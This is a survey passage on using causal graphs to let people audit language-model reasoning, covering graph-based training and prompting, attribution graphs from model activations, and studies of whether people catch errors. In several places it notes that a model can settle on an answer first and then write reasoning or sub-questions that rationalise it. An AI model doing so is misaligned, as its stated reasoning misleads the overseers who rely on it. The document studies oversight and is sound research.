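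The medical answer key comes from associations in patient records. A pair is labelled "more" if the disease is sufficiently more common among patients with the feature than among those without it. In the clinic's records, heart attacks were more common among statin users than among other patients, so this rule could label statins as raising the risk, and a system that correctly answered "less" would be marked wrong. The Chagas question has a related problem, since noticing fatigue does not change whether someone is infected. Lan and colleagues call these labels proxies and warn against treating the system's outputs as clinical conclusions.

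### Training a model to write the graph first

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes CDCR-SFT, a training method in which the language model does the whole task. The researchers trained models on about 25,000 examples, each with a question, a causal graph, a series of steps that refer to the graph, and an answer. DeepSeek R1 wrote the examples from known graphs, and the researchers kept those with the right answer. They also added copies with the variables and arrows shuffled, which should discourage a model from relying on their order.

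On CLADDER, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs, the trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.3%, compared with 72.9% for the best prompting method and 94.8% for people. On the science questions from WIQA, it scored 55.7%, compared with 52.4%. The training examples came from CLADDER, although their graphs and stories differed from those in the test, so the method probably helped mainly on that type of problem.

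Lan and colleagues report that Causal-Audit beats CDCR-SFT on the same science questions by 12 points with Llama and 20 points with Mistral. But their Causal-Audit scores are the best of several attempts, while their CDCR-SFT scores match the three-run averages that Li and colleagues published.

High accuracy doesn't show that the trained model uses its graph. Training minimises

−Σ log P(next token | question and all earlier tokens),

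where a token is a word or part of a word. The sum covers the graph, the steps and the answer, so the model learns to write all three correctly. But when it predicts the answer, the question is still in view. In every training example the graph and the answer agree, so a model that works out the answer directly from the question can do just as well as one that reads it off the graph. Only examples in which the two conflict can tell these models apart.

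### Swapping the graph for its opposite

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. Each problem lists which of a few lettered variables are correlated and which are independent, then gives a claim such as "A and C have a common effect". The claim counts as true only if it holds for every graph in the equivalence class. The model first writes a single graph representing the whole class, leaving links undirected where their direction is undecided. In a second turn, it receives that graph back and judges the claim.

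Writing the graph raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100, averaged over three runs. The form of the record mattered, since in a separate single-run comparison, a model that wrote its first-turn analysis as ordinary prose did worse than one that answered in a single turn.

For 192 problems, the researchers then replaced the correct graph with a different valid graph that made the opposite answer true. As a control, they only reordered the items in the correct graph:

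| What the model saw in the second turn | Answer followed the swapped graph | Answer changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and claim only | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and original problem | 28.1% | 3.1% |

When the problem was hidden, the model nearly always followed the graph and ignored the order of its parts. This is the clearest evidence that a language model's answer can depend on a stated causal graph.

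With the problem visible, the answer followed the swapped graph in just over a quarter of cases. The model was right not to follow the swapped graph, which contradicted the problem. But in normal use the second turn includes the problem, so an overseer who edits the graph can't rely on the answer changing to match. The graph and the answer can also agree without either depending on the other. In one full run, the model's answer agreed with its own graph in 98.7% of the cases where the graph was valid, with the problem visible throughout.

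Lettered variables also make this an easy case, because the model has no information about A and C except what is in the problem. Its training data includes a great deal about statins, so in a medical question it might answer from that instead of from an edited graph, even with the problem hidden.

Most of the method's remaining mistakes came from writing the graph rather than reading it. Sun and colleagues gave the model correct graphs for 128 problems, along with the problem text, and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.9%. The entire gain came from six problems for which the model had failed to produce a usable graph. An overseer of this system should therefore spend most of their effort checking the graph.

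### Showing each step only its parents' answers

*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, October 2026) introduced CausalCoT, a program that breaks a question into small sub-questions and arranges them in a graph. An arrow from one sub-question to another means that the second needs the first one's answer, so this is an inference graph rather than a world graph. The program then puts each sub-question to the model in a fresh prompt that contains only the answers it depends on, which keeps the original problem hidden at every step.

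For the clinic's question, the sub-questions might be:

1. What does a statin do to cholesterol?
2. What does lower cholesterol do to the risk of a heart attack?
3. Given those two answers, what does a statin do to the risk?

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can look back at the whole question when it writes the last line. Here the third prompt contains only the first two answers and the sub-question itself. For a fixed sub-question, the original question therefore has no other way to reach the model:

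P(answer | parents' answers, original question) = P(answer | parents' answers).

This rules out the direct arrow in the "full connection" structure, however the model was trained. Across a range of reasoning tests, CausalCoT raised causal sensitivity, a measure of how much answers respond to changes in the intermediate steps, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 21 over the strongest rival method, while accuracy stayed competitive. Gjoreski also reports that correcting one step changes the later steps predictably, which would let an overseer fix a mistake without starting again.

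Isolating the reasoning in a fresh prompt is stricter than some alternatives. *CASE* (2026) trains a model to answer from its reasoning and blocks the direct connection from the question to the answer. But the model still processes the reasoning text with the question in its context, so its internal representations of that text can carry information about the question. A fresh prompt discards those representations and keeps only the text.

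The third sub-question mentions statins and heart attacks, so the model can still disregard both parents and answer "lower" from memory. Isolation controls only what is in the prompt, and the model keeps what it learned in training. Replacing "statin" and "heart attack" with letters would prevent the model from answering from memory, but this works only for steps that combine earlier answers, because the first two steps need medical knowledge.

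A step can also be wrong when the graph is right. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* describes an earlier system that predicted each variable from its parents' values. In some experiments, the models received the true graph but still failed at some counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would have happened if a variable had been different. The errors came from the prediction step. The newest model tested is from 2024, and current models probably make fewer such errors. For an audit, a wrong prediction from known parents is at least easier to locate than a mistake in a page of prose.

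The choice of sub-questions is harder to check. A model has to see the whole question to propose them, so it could settle on an answer first and then choose sub-questions that lead to it. The three sub-questions above never mention age, and no later step can introduce it, because each step receives only its parents' answers. If the clinic had asked the model to interpret its raw figures, a decomposition without age would have led to "raise" through steps that each followed correctly from the last.

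The sub-questions also have to be small. A graph with one node containing the entire question would satisfy the isolation rule but reveal nothing about the reasoning. An overseer therefore has to check that each sub-question is simple enough to verify, that none are missing, and that the answers follow from one another.

### Giving a graph to an agent

Whether a model's output depends on the stated graph matters even more when the model takes actions. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) give agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, causal graphs of the systems they operate. In a retail system, an arrow could show that changing a payment affects a shipment. The abstract of July 2026 reports that agents in dialogue and narrative settings often ignored a raw list of arrows unless the prompt included a short "anchor" that drew attention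 to the relevant part.

The later version tests how much this matters on customer service tasks. Agents with the true causal graph succeeded 45% of the time, and highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised this to 75% without changing the graph. With a graph that the system had discovered itself, success rose from 45% to 60%. Song and Cai treat these as diagnostic comparisons, not precise measurements.

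In a simulated household, giving agents the true graph barely changed how many tasks they completed. Agents with the graph completed 42.5% of 134 tasks, and agents with no model of the environment completed 41.8%, a difference of one task. The presence of the true graph in a logged prompt is therefore poor evidence that the agent used it.

Song and Cai's own system, CausalCompose, has an optional control mode that checks each action against the graph before the agent carries it out. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the agent must revise the action. CausalCompose completed 49.6% of the household tasks, more than any of the alternatives. An overseer could trace a rejected action to the arrow that ruled it out, but the graph would not show why the model proposed it.

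## Graphs of the model's own inference, from its behaviour and its activations

Researchers can apply causal discovery to a model's own inference to find out why it proposed an action or gave an answer. This produces an inference graph instead of a world graph.

The advantage is that interventions on a model are easy. A researcher can give it a patient's description, delete one symptom, and rerun the model with everything else unchanged, thousands of times if necessary.

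Some inference graphs come from a model's behaviour, meaning the text it receives and the answers it gives. Others come from its activations, the numbers the network computes in between.

### Chains of edited texts

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build a graph from behaviour in four phases:

1. Predicted labels. The model classifies every text, for example as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Its answers replace the correct ones, because the graph has to explain the model's mistakes too.
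2. Concepts. The model reads small batches of texts and names concepts that distinguish the classes, such as facial pressure. For each text, it then marks which classes each concept supports. With three diseases, a concept has 2³ = 8 possible values, from "supports none" to "supports all three". The program discards concepts that seldom help to tell the classes apart.
3. Counterfactual chains. The model rewrites a text to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one class. To weaken light sensitivity as a sign of migraine, it might remove the remark that a headache gets worse in the light. The program keeps the new text if the model now marks that concept as intended and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times. A chain lasts 11 steps, so with five concepts one description can yield up to 55 new ones.
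4. Causal discovery. An algorithm called σ-CG draws a graph from the table of concept values and predictions. Unlike PC, it allows loops. A model might take fever as a reason to read tiredness as a sign of influenza, and tiredness as a reason to read fever the same way.

The researchers also require that no arrow enters the text or leaves the prediction, and that the text influences the prediction only through the concepts.

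They applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. The models diagnosed synthetic patients, judged whether film reviews were positive, and chose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. In the third task each question got its own graph, because a good answer about food has little in common with a good answer about programming.

To test the graphs, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the language model's answer from the concepts with arrows into it. They compared this with other combinations of concepts, each missing at least one of those parents. Each cell gives the accuracy with the graph's parents, then the average for the other combinations:

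| Task | Gemini 2 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-14B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 67%, 61% | 67%, 59% | 63%, 56% | 33% |
| Film reviews | 80%, 77% | 84%, 78% | 80%, 75% | 50% |
| Better answer | 79%, 74% | 83%, 78% | 64%, 62% | 50% |

The parents did better in all nine comparisons, and they ranked among the three best combinations at least half the time in every setting. But they failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses. Either the models used something that isn't in the graph, or the statistical model was too simple to combine the concepts the way the models did.

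This test also can't check most of the arrows. The prediction has no outgoing arrows, so its parents should be the concepts that predict it best, and ordinary statistics could find those without causal assumptions. Good predictions don't show whether an arrow between fever and tiredness points the right way. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not directly verified longer chains.

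The graphs became more stable as the chains grew. The number of arrows that differed between successive graphs fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen, and levelled off slightly above zero for gpt-oss. However, the researchers ran the concept-naming phase only once because of its cost, so a second run might produce different concepts and so a different graph.

That risk looks small for the diagnosis task, where all three models named fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity. For film reviews, the only concept they all named was enjoyment. The researchers take this small overlap as a sign that the models reason differently, but the models could also have used different words for the same concepts. Two of gpt-oss's concepts, "recommendation" and "overall quality", nearly restate the verdict they are supposed to explain.

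### What the behavioural graph assumes

The same model names the concepts, marks them in each text, writes the edits and checks them. If it confuses facial pressure with headache, it will probably do so at every step, and the graph may still look consistent. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest checking the work with human audits or other models.

The rule that no arrow leaves the prediction creates a bigger problem. A model might settle on "migraine" first and then mark each symptom as supporting it, much as models in earlier experiments wrote plausible arguments for an answer that a hint had given them. The true arrows would then run from the prediction to the concepts, but the rule forbids this, so the algorithm would have to present those rationalisations as causes.

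The rule that text affects the model's choice only through the named concepts fails in the third task, where swapping the order of the two answers changed the choice in more than 30% of cases. The researchers balanced the data by presenting each pair in both orders, but the concepts they list for a food question are qualities such as clarity and practicality. An overseer who read that graph would not learn that answer order matters.

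Nobody knows a language model's true inference graph at this level, so the researchers couldn't count wrong arrows as they could in a benchmark test. A partial substitute would be to train a model to follow a known rule, such as diagnosing influenza whenever a text mentions fever, and check whether the method recovers that rule.

### What a model's choices reveal about its knowledge

Behaviour can also reveal a world graph. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An observer can recover that model from the agent's choices.

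The stress survey shows how this works. Half the people are stressed and 80% of stressed people sleep badly, but the survey can't show which causes which. Now an agent has to bet on whether a person will sleep badly. Before each bet, a lottery with known odds picks an intervention. With probability p, experimenters make the person stressed. Otherwise, they make the person sleep well. The chance of bad sleep is then

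p × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

If stress causes bad sleep, this chance is 0.8p, and a well-informed agent switches its bet to "sleeps badly" when p passes 0.625. If bad sleep causes stress, the chance is 0.5p, so the agent never has reason to switch. An observer who sees only the bets can therefore tell apart two graphs that fit the survey equally well. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the agent's payoff.

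The theorem requires several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but treating one doesn't.
- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are.
- The agent knows what has changed and makes the best choice after every such change. The changes include resetting any variable in the environment, even one it can't observe, and lotteries over these resets.
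- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable influences the outcome without changing the expected payoff.

If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model that may miss the weaker arrows. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge. They also expect the result to extend to agents that influence their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

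No language model is known to meet these conditions in full. Even if one did, the theorem would give an overseer a way to find out what the model knows about statins, but not how it reached the answer "lower". A huge table listing the best bet for every lottery would meet the conditions, although looking up a row involves no causal reasoning. The table could even have been copied from a textbook, so the theorem doesn't refute the "causal parrots" argument.

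### Causal Concept Graphs

Researchers study the steps by looking at the model's activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network to translate the activations into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) applied causal discovery to such features. They took activations from layer 12 of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium, a small and now very old model, and translated them into 256 features, of which 13 were active for each prompt. They then fitted linear equations that predict each of the 64 most common features from the others, with a penalty for loops. This produced one graph for each of three sets of reasoning questions, each with 226 to 260 arrows.

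The test sets a feature to zero and measures the effect on the features it points to in the graph. Features with many outgoing arrows averaged 5.65, where a score of 1 means no more effect than random features. Features chosen by how much their activity varied scored 3.38.

These scores provide almost no evidence about GPT-2, because the researchers calculated the effects from the fitted equations without switching anything off in the network. The scores therefore show that features with many arrows have large effects if the arrows are right. Many of the random features had no outgoing arrows, which made the ratios very high. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing only features with at least one outgoing arrow.

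The arrows are also doubtful. GPT-2 computes layer 12 from layer 11, so features in layer 12 can't influence each other while the model processes a prompt. Those that occur together must do so because of earlier layers or the prompt, which act as hidden common causes.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method in 2025 that does test its arrows inside the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build what they call an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

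1. They train a replacement for the parts of the network that process information at each word. It has up to 30 million features, and each feature can contribute to all later layers.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The replacement uses these patterns unchanged. "Error nodes" make up any difference between its activations and the original ones.
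3. They calculate each arrow's strength by multiplying the activity of the source feature by the weight that connects it to the target. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow has a strength of 1. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows.
4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, then group similar features by hand.
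5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used "Texas" as an intermediate step without writing it.

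The swap is the internal counterpart of editing a written chain of thought, and it can reveal steps the text leaves out. For example, when the model wrote a rhyming poem, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word.

Attribution graphs still explain only part of what a model does:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement alone picks the same next word as the original (small test model) | 50% |
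| Influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, not to error nodes (same model) | 61% |
| Correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | about 25% |

The first test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the figure for ordinary text might be different. Predictions about interventions were fairly accurate one layer later but much less accurate over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and treat the graphs as hypotheses to test.

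Fixed attention patterns can also hide the step an overseer most wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after "(B)" in the prompt, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In another case, where the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

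Later work has improved the method and made it more widely available. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the work of grouping features by hand, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the share of influence that traces back to the prompt from 57.7% to 61.7%. More than a third still came from error nodes. Anthropic has released its tools, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays the graphs, describes replications by researchers from several organisations. Outsiders can use the tools only on models whose weights they can access, so an outside audit of Claude would still depend on Anthropic.

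*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, uses activations to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The method measures each activation's average causal effect on later output across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The paper compares these concepts to the small part of human thought that people can report. If the comparison holds, a graph drawn from what a model writes will miss most of the model's inference, even if the text is accurate.

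### Several explanations for one network

Even an inference graph that passed every test might not be the only one to do so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. These are two ways to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so they have different inference graphs.

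One network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and the search found 85. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways, which gave 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas and looking for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula. When they widened the hidden layers of such networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

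Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

The 159 matches passed a test based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually test this by copying some of the network's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. The test needs a map of which activations correspond to which step.

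Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be as complex as we like, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, such as that every layer preserves enough information to distinguish all the inputs. Roughly, a complex map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and compute new activations that produce the required answer, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

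They also showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. Using a complex map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which rotate the activations without doing further computation. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. This is a good defence of the usual practice, but networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it.

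Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. This limits the theorem more than the experiment, because they measured the match on examples they hadn't used to fit the map.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more practical reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

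Attribution graphs have a similar problem. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", one version of the replacement model produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Another version, whose features could contribute to several layers, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that its causal structure differs from that of the original model. An overseer who counted the steps in either graph would be measuring partly the replacement model and not just the original.

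This resembles the equivalence classes of graphs in observational data, except that an experiment can show which of those graphs is right. With a language model, researchers can already run any experiment they like and know every connection in the network. They still have to decide how to summarise millions of small calculations as a few steps, and repeating the same tests won't settle how to do so.

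An overseer can still rely on what all adequate explanations share. If changing a patient's sex changes the model's answer about statins, any explanation that correctly predicts the model's answers has to include that influence. It is harder to establish whether the model first worked out the effect on cholesterol or went straight to heart attacks, and the answer may depend on how the researchers chose to divide the network.

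## Studies of use: what people can check with a graph

Even a graph that correctly describes a model's inference won't help an overseer who can't find the mistakes in that inference. Accuracy scores don't measure whether people can find mistakes, because a reader may miss the only wrong arrow in a graph that scores well. Researchers measure this by planting mistakes in a model's reasoning, showing the reasoning to some people as a graph and to others as text, and counting how many mistakes each group finds.

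### Finding errors in a graph and in text

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted mistake. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats. Three of the formats were interactive and added features such as colour-coded numbers and a summary of the problem.

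| Format | Right verdict | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have got 90% of the verdicts right, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is better evidence because it is harder to guess. Students using any of the three interactive formats did this better than students reading ordinary text. But the accuracy of their verdicts didn't differ significantly among the three formats, so much of the benefit may come from the added features and not from the graph. The differences in time could be due to chance.

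*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving 204 people the same statements either as organised text or as an argument map, a diagram of which premises support or oppose a conclusion. Participants answered a puzzle, read a model's rationale, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

On logic puzzles in words, people with the map followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often and replaced them with the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On visual pattern puzzles, people with the map did worse. They corrected wrong rationales 23 points less often and rejected right ones 19 points more often. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7. Yet people were more satisfied with the map on the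 visual puzzles and with the text on the word puzzles, so their preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the task. In a word puzzle, each node is a logical step that a reader can compare with the question. In a visual puzzle, the map describes shapes in words, which the reader has to translate back into shapes.

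Graphs may also work less well for long reasoning. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried a diagram of nodes and links with four experts and dropped it because crossing links made dense reasoning hard to follow. Their main study compared two other visual layouts with raw text. The 18 participants understood a model's reasoning more accurately with the layouts and felt that it took less effort.

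### Studies of causal graphs

None of these displays was a causal graph. There appears to be no controlled study in which people look for wrong arrows in a causal graph drawn from a model's output.

In the closest study, *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people causal graphs of education and the economy, with either a plain explanation or a story. People answered 87.9% of questions correctly with the plain explanation and 91.5% with the story, but in the main analysis this difference could have been due to chance. Everyone saw the same reviewed graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a graph works better than text or helps people find errors.

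In separate sessions, Deng and colleagues let 24 people choose what to read. All of them used the graph or its numbers to orient themselves, but 20 turned to the plain text to check details, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. An auditor would also need to know this, because "statins affect cholesterol" is true whether statins raise or lower it.

Expertise may not help people use a causal diagram. *How causal information affects decisions* found that diagrams could make choices less accurate on familiar topics, and that for people with more experience they either made no difference or did harm. A follow-up, *Causal information changes how we reason*, suggests that people choose worse when a diagram seems to conflict with their beliefs. It also cites evidence that showing only the relevant paths improves accuracy. These studies tested how well people make decisions, but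 did not test whether they can find errors in a diagram. Relying on prior knowledge might help with finding errors, for example by letting a cardiologist notice a wrong arrow.

### Records that people can check against something else

People solving the word puzzles could compare the map with the question. Some systems provide a similar check by linking each part of a record to its source.

In *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026), a language model turns passages into short statements, such as "Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese", with supporting quotations. A program finds where each quotation appears in the passage. The model then translates a question into a database query, and the database computes the answer and records which statements it combined. The answer has to depend on the record, as in Causal-Audit's sum.

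The system answered 327 of 400 questions, and 311 of the answers had a complete trail back to the text. Some trails exposed mistakes behind correct answers, which an overseer who checked only the answers would have missed. The system correctly answered that the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from India, but the word "Indian" in its source described the film, not the director. It also gave the right year, 1986, for when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, but its query never established who published the game.

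El Amrani and Galárraga don't report how common such mistakes were. The language model also had the expected answers while it built the graphs and queries, so the system would probably do worse on new questions. A trail also doesn't show why an answer is missing. One query failed because the graph listed the same man under two identifiers, which the researchers found only by inspecting the graph directly.

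Many other systems search a graph for evidence and then have a language model write the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that parts of the graph that a model visited but didn't cite could also influence its answer, so a list of citations may be incomplete even if every citation is correct.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a clinical engine that explains its conclusions with fixed rules instead of a language model. The researchers checked 33,867 records, three for each of 11,289 patients (one per disease). Every record contained the required fields, and every source link worked. In 0.71% of about 1.7 million rows of evidence, the system's files were inconsistent about whether the evidence was missing. A separate checking program caught all 450 faults the researchers planted, such as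 a reference to a rule that doesn't exist.

Das and colleagues say this establishes structural auditability but not clinical correctness. A field passes if it isn't empty, so a false medical rule could pass every check. If the engine wrongly recorded a test as done, it might not recommend that test, and only the patient's original records would reveal the mistake.

The explicit rules did make one kind of error easy to trace. When the researchers made the engine treat partly recorded evidence as missing, its recommendations changed in 20 of 90 cases. In ten of these, all involving dengue, it recommended rest and fluids instead of an urgent review. Replaying the rules showed which piece of evidence caused each change.

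### An audit of ten arrows

Suppose the clinic asks a model whether phoning patients about their statins would prevent heart attacks, and the model draws a causal graph with ten arrows. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Best available check | Arrows | What it could expose | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | statin use → cholesterol<br>cholesterol → heart attack<br>statin use → blood sugar<br>smoking → heart attack | A claim that the research contradicts | 15 minutes each |
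| The clinic's records | age → statin use<br>sex → statin use | A link that isn't there | 1 hour each |
| An experiment | phone call → statin use<br>stress → statin use | A reversed arrow or a hidden common cause | Months |
| Asking the model again | health awareness → statin use<br>health awareness → smoking | A vague or inconsistent answer | 5 minutes each |

The clinic's records are enough for age and sex because a drug can't change either, so only one direction is possible. The records can't show whether the phone calls work, because nurses may call the patients who are most likely to listen, and those patients would take their statins more regularly even if the calls did nothing. To find out, the clinic would have to phone a random half of its patients and compare how regularly the two halves take their statins.

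Nobody at the clinic measures "health awareness", and the model's output gives no source for it. If the model repeats both arrows, the auditor learns only that its answer is stable, which doesn't make it true. But if the model, when asked, defines the term as attending annual check-ups, the clinic can look for a link in its records.

The desk work takes 3 hours and 10 minutes and leaves four of the ten arrows unverified. The auditor also has to consider the pairs of variables that the model left unconnected. Ten variables make 45 pairs, so there are 35 of these, and at two minutes each they add 70 minutes. One of these pairs is age and heart attack. An analyst who trusted that omission wouldn't adjust for age, and the clinic's statins would look dangerous again.

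A second auditor might disagree with the first. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical raters each made 3,000 judgements about whether a causal link was present in a text. Their agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For *C²DLM* (2025), two people used web searches to help them check 311 items from model-drawn graphs, and gave similar overall scores of 94.8% and 92.0%.

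People could check a graph faster if the model recorded its evidence for each arrow. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes hospital graphs that average about 14 variables and 21 arrows. For each arrow it draws, the model gives a one-sentence reason and an exact quotation from the patient's timeline. If this cut each check to three minutes, 21 arrows would take about an hour. However, a quotation may show that two events happened without showing that one caused the other. The program also adds arrows from a patient's initial characteristics to every later event, and the model supplies no quotations for these.

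DEMOCRITUS turned generated sentences into 57,390 relations, too many for this kind of audit. At 15 minutes each, checking them all against published research would take about 14,350 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Even at three minutes each, it would take more than a year and a half. An auditor could instead check a random sample of 400 in 100 hours and estimate the share of wrong relations to within about five percentage points. That would help someone decide whether to use the graph at all, but it wouldn't show which of the other 56,990 relations are wrong.

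### Having a model do the checking

Having a language model review the arrows takes much less effort. In *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing*, Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT an existing causal graph to review, typically one that an algorithm had inferred from data. ChatGPT considered one arrow at a time and suggested which way it should point and which common causes or mediators might be missing. The system, an early prototype, summarised the arguments in charts for a human analyst, who could then direct the arrow, collect more data or test another hypothesis.

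*Causal-Copilot* (2025) has a language model review arrows with moderate statistical support. The model may remove or reverse these arrows, and it may restore others that the data only weakly support. Users can then revise the graph.

A model can help by identifying possible problems in a graph, which an auditor can then check. A finding that the graph is correct is weaker evidence, especially if the same model drew the graph. In the clinic example, a model could flag that nurses choose whom to phone, but it couldn't establish whether the calls work.

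### Unearned trust and definite claims

The main worry is that people will trust a tidy graph without checking it. The best evidence for this comes from the visual puzzles, where people liked the map and read it faster but made worse decisions.

Other explanations can persuade people too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. There were 25 people in each group, and half of the answers were wrong:

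| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% and the rise to 58.0% could both easily be chance. The results still suggest that reading a model's full reasoning makes people more willing to accept right answers without making them better at rejecting wrong ones.

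*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people trusted a model mainly when they agreed with its answer, even if its reasoning was flawed, and that those who trusted it more detected fewer errors. A cardiologist who already believes that statins lower the risk of heart attacks may therefore approve a bad graph that ends in "lower".

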